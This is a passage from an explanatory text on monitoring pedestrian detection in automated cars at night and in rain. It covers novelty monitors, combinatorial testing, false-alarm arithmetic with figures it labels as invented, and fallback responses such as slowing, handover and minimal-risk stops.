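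If noise and rain hide a pedestrian completely, the detector's features may closely resemble those of an empty road, which is common in the training data. A novelty monitor may then fail to flag the missed pedestrian. Conversely, a robust detector might handle an unfamiliar image well. A monitor for novelty and a monitor for errors therefore need separate tests.

Another option is to monitor the combination directly. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, propose using combinatorial testing to find the conditions in which a model works and to recognize when it is leaving them. A car could read its light sensor, its rain sensor and a map of street lighting, then look up the current combination in a table of test results. If the table had no result for rain on an unlit road, the car could raise an alarm, even if the image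 looked familiar. The check covers only the chosen factors, so it can't detect dirt on the lens if the car has no way to measure it.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the share of unsafe conditions in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe conditions in which it raises one. The figures below are invented because measured rates for combinations of weather and light appear to be scarce, and rates for darkness or rain alone can't replace them.

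Suppose rainy nights make up 2% of driving and are the only unsafe condition. A monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of other conditions. In 10,000 one-minute periods of driving, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would raise only 49 false alarms, and almost four in five alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate has such a large effect because safe conditions are far more common than unsafe ones.

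Checking every image makes false alarms more frequent. At 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% per image would produce 108 false alarms an hour. The monitor could wait for ten alarms in a row, which would take a third of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. But errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so this would remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent.

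According to the 2025 work on safety assurance, a monitor has to detect gradual changes across many inputs as well as single odd ones. Rain usually lasts for minutes, so a monitor could average over ten seconds and still react early in a shower. A car that drives out of a lit tunnel into a dark downpour can't wait that long, so its monitor would also need a faster check for sudden changes.

Estimating a monitor's detection rate on rainy nights also requires images of rainy nights. If the monitor raises an alarm on 16 of 20 rainy nights, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, the same range as for the detector above. A manufacturer that lacks such images for training therefore probably also lacks them for checking the monitor.

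### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

An alarm protects people only if the car can respond safely. Slowing down is often the mildest response, and it can make up for a shorter detection range. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. It needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 11 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians up to 20 metres away on a rainy night, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed. Slowing down doesn't help if the detector misses the pedestrian at every distance.

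The car could instead hand control to a person. If the driver needs ten seconds to look up and take over, a car travelling at 50 km/h must drive itself for about another 139 metres. The driver would also start with a poor view of the road in the dark and rain. A fully driverless car may have nobody on board who can drive.

The last option is to stop. ISO's draft uses the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for the actions a system takes to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the roadside. UNECE has also discussed a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and limits on how hard the car may brake. Stopping is also risky, particularly in a traffic lane on a dark, wet road where the drivers behind can't see well either.

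All three responses begin after the car has entered the difficult conditions. To find a safe place to stop, it may have to rely on the same camera and detector that caused the alarm. A forecast or a report from another car could let it turn back earlier, but a sudden shower may come without warning. The manufacturer therefore needs to test the slowdown, handover and stop on rainy nights, even if the car's ODD excludes them.
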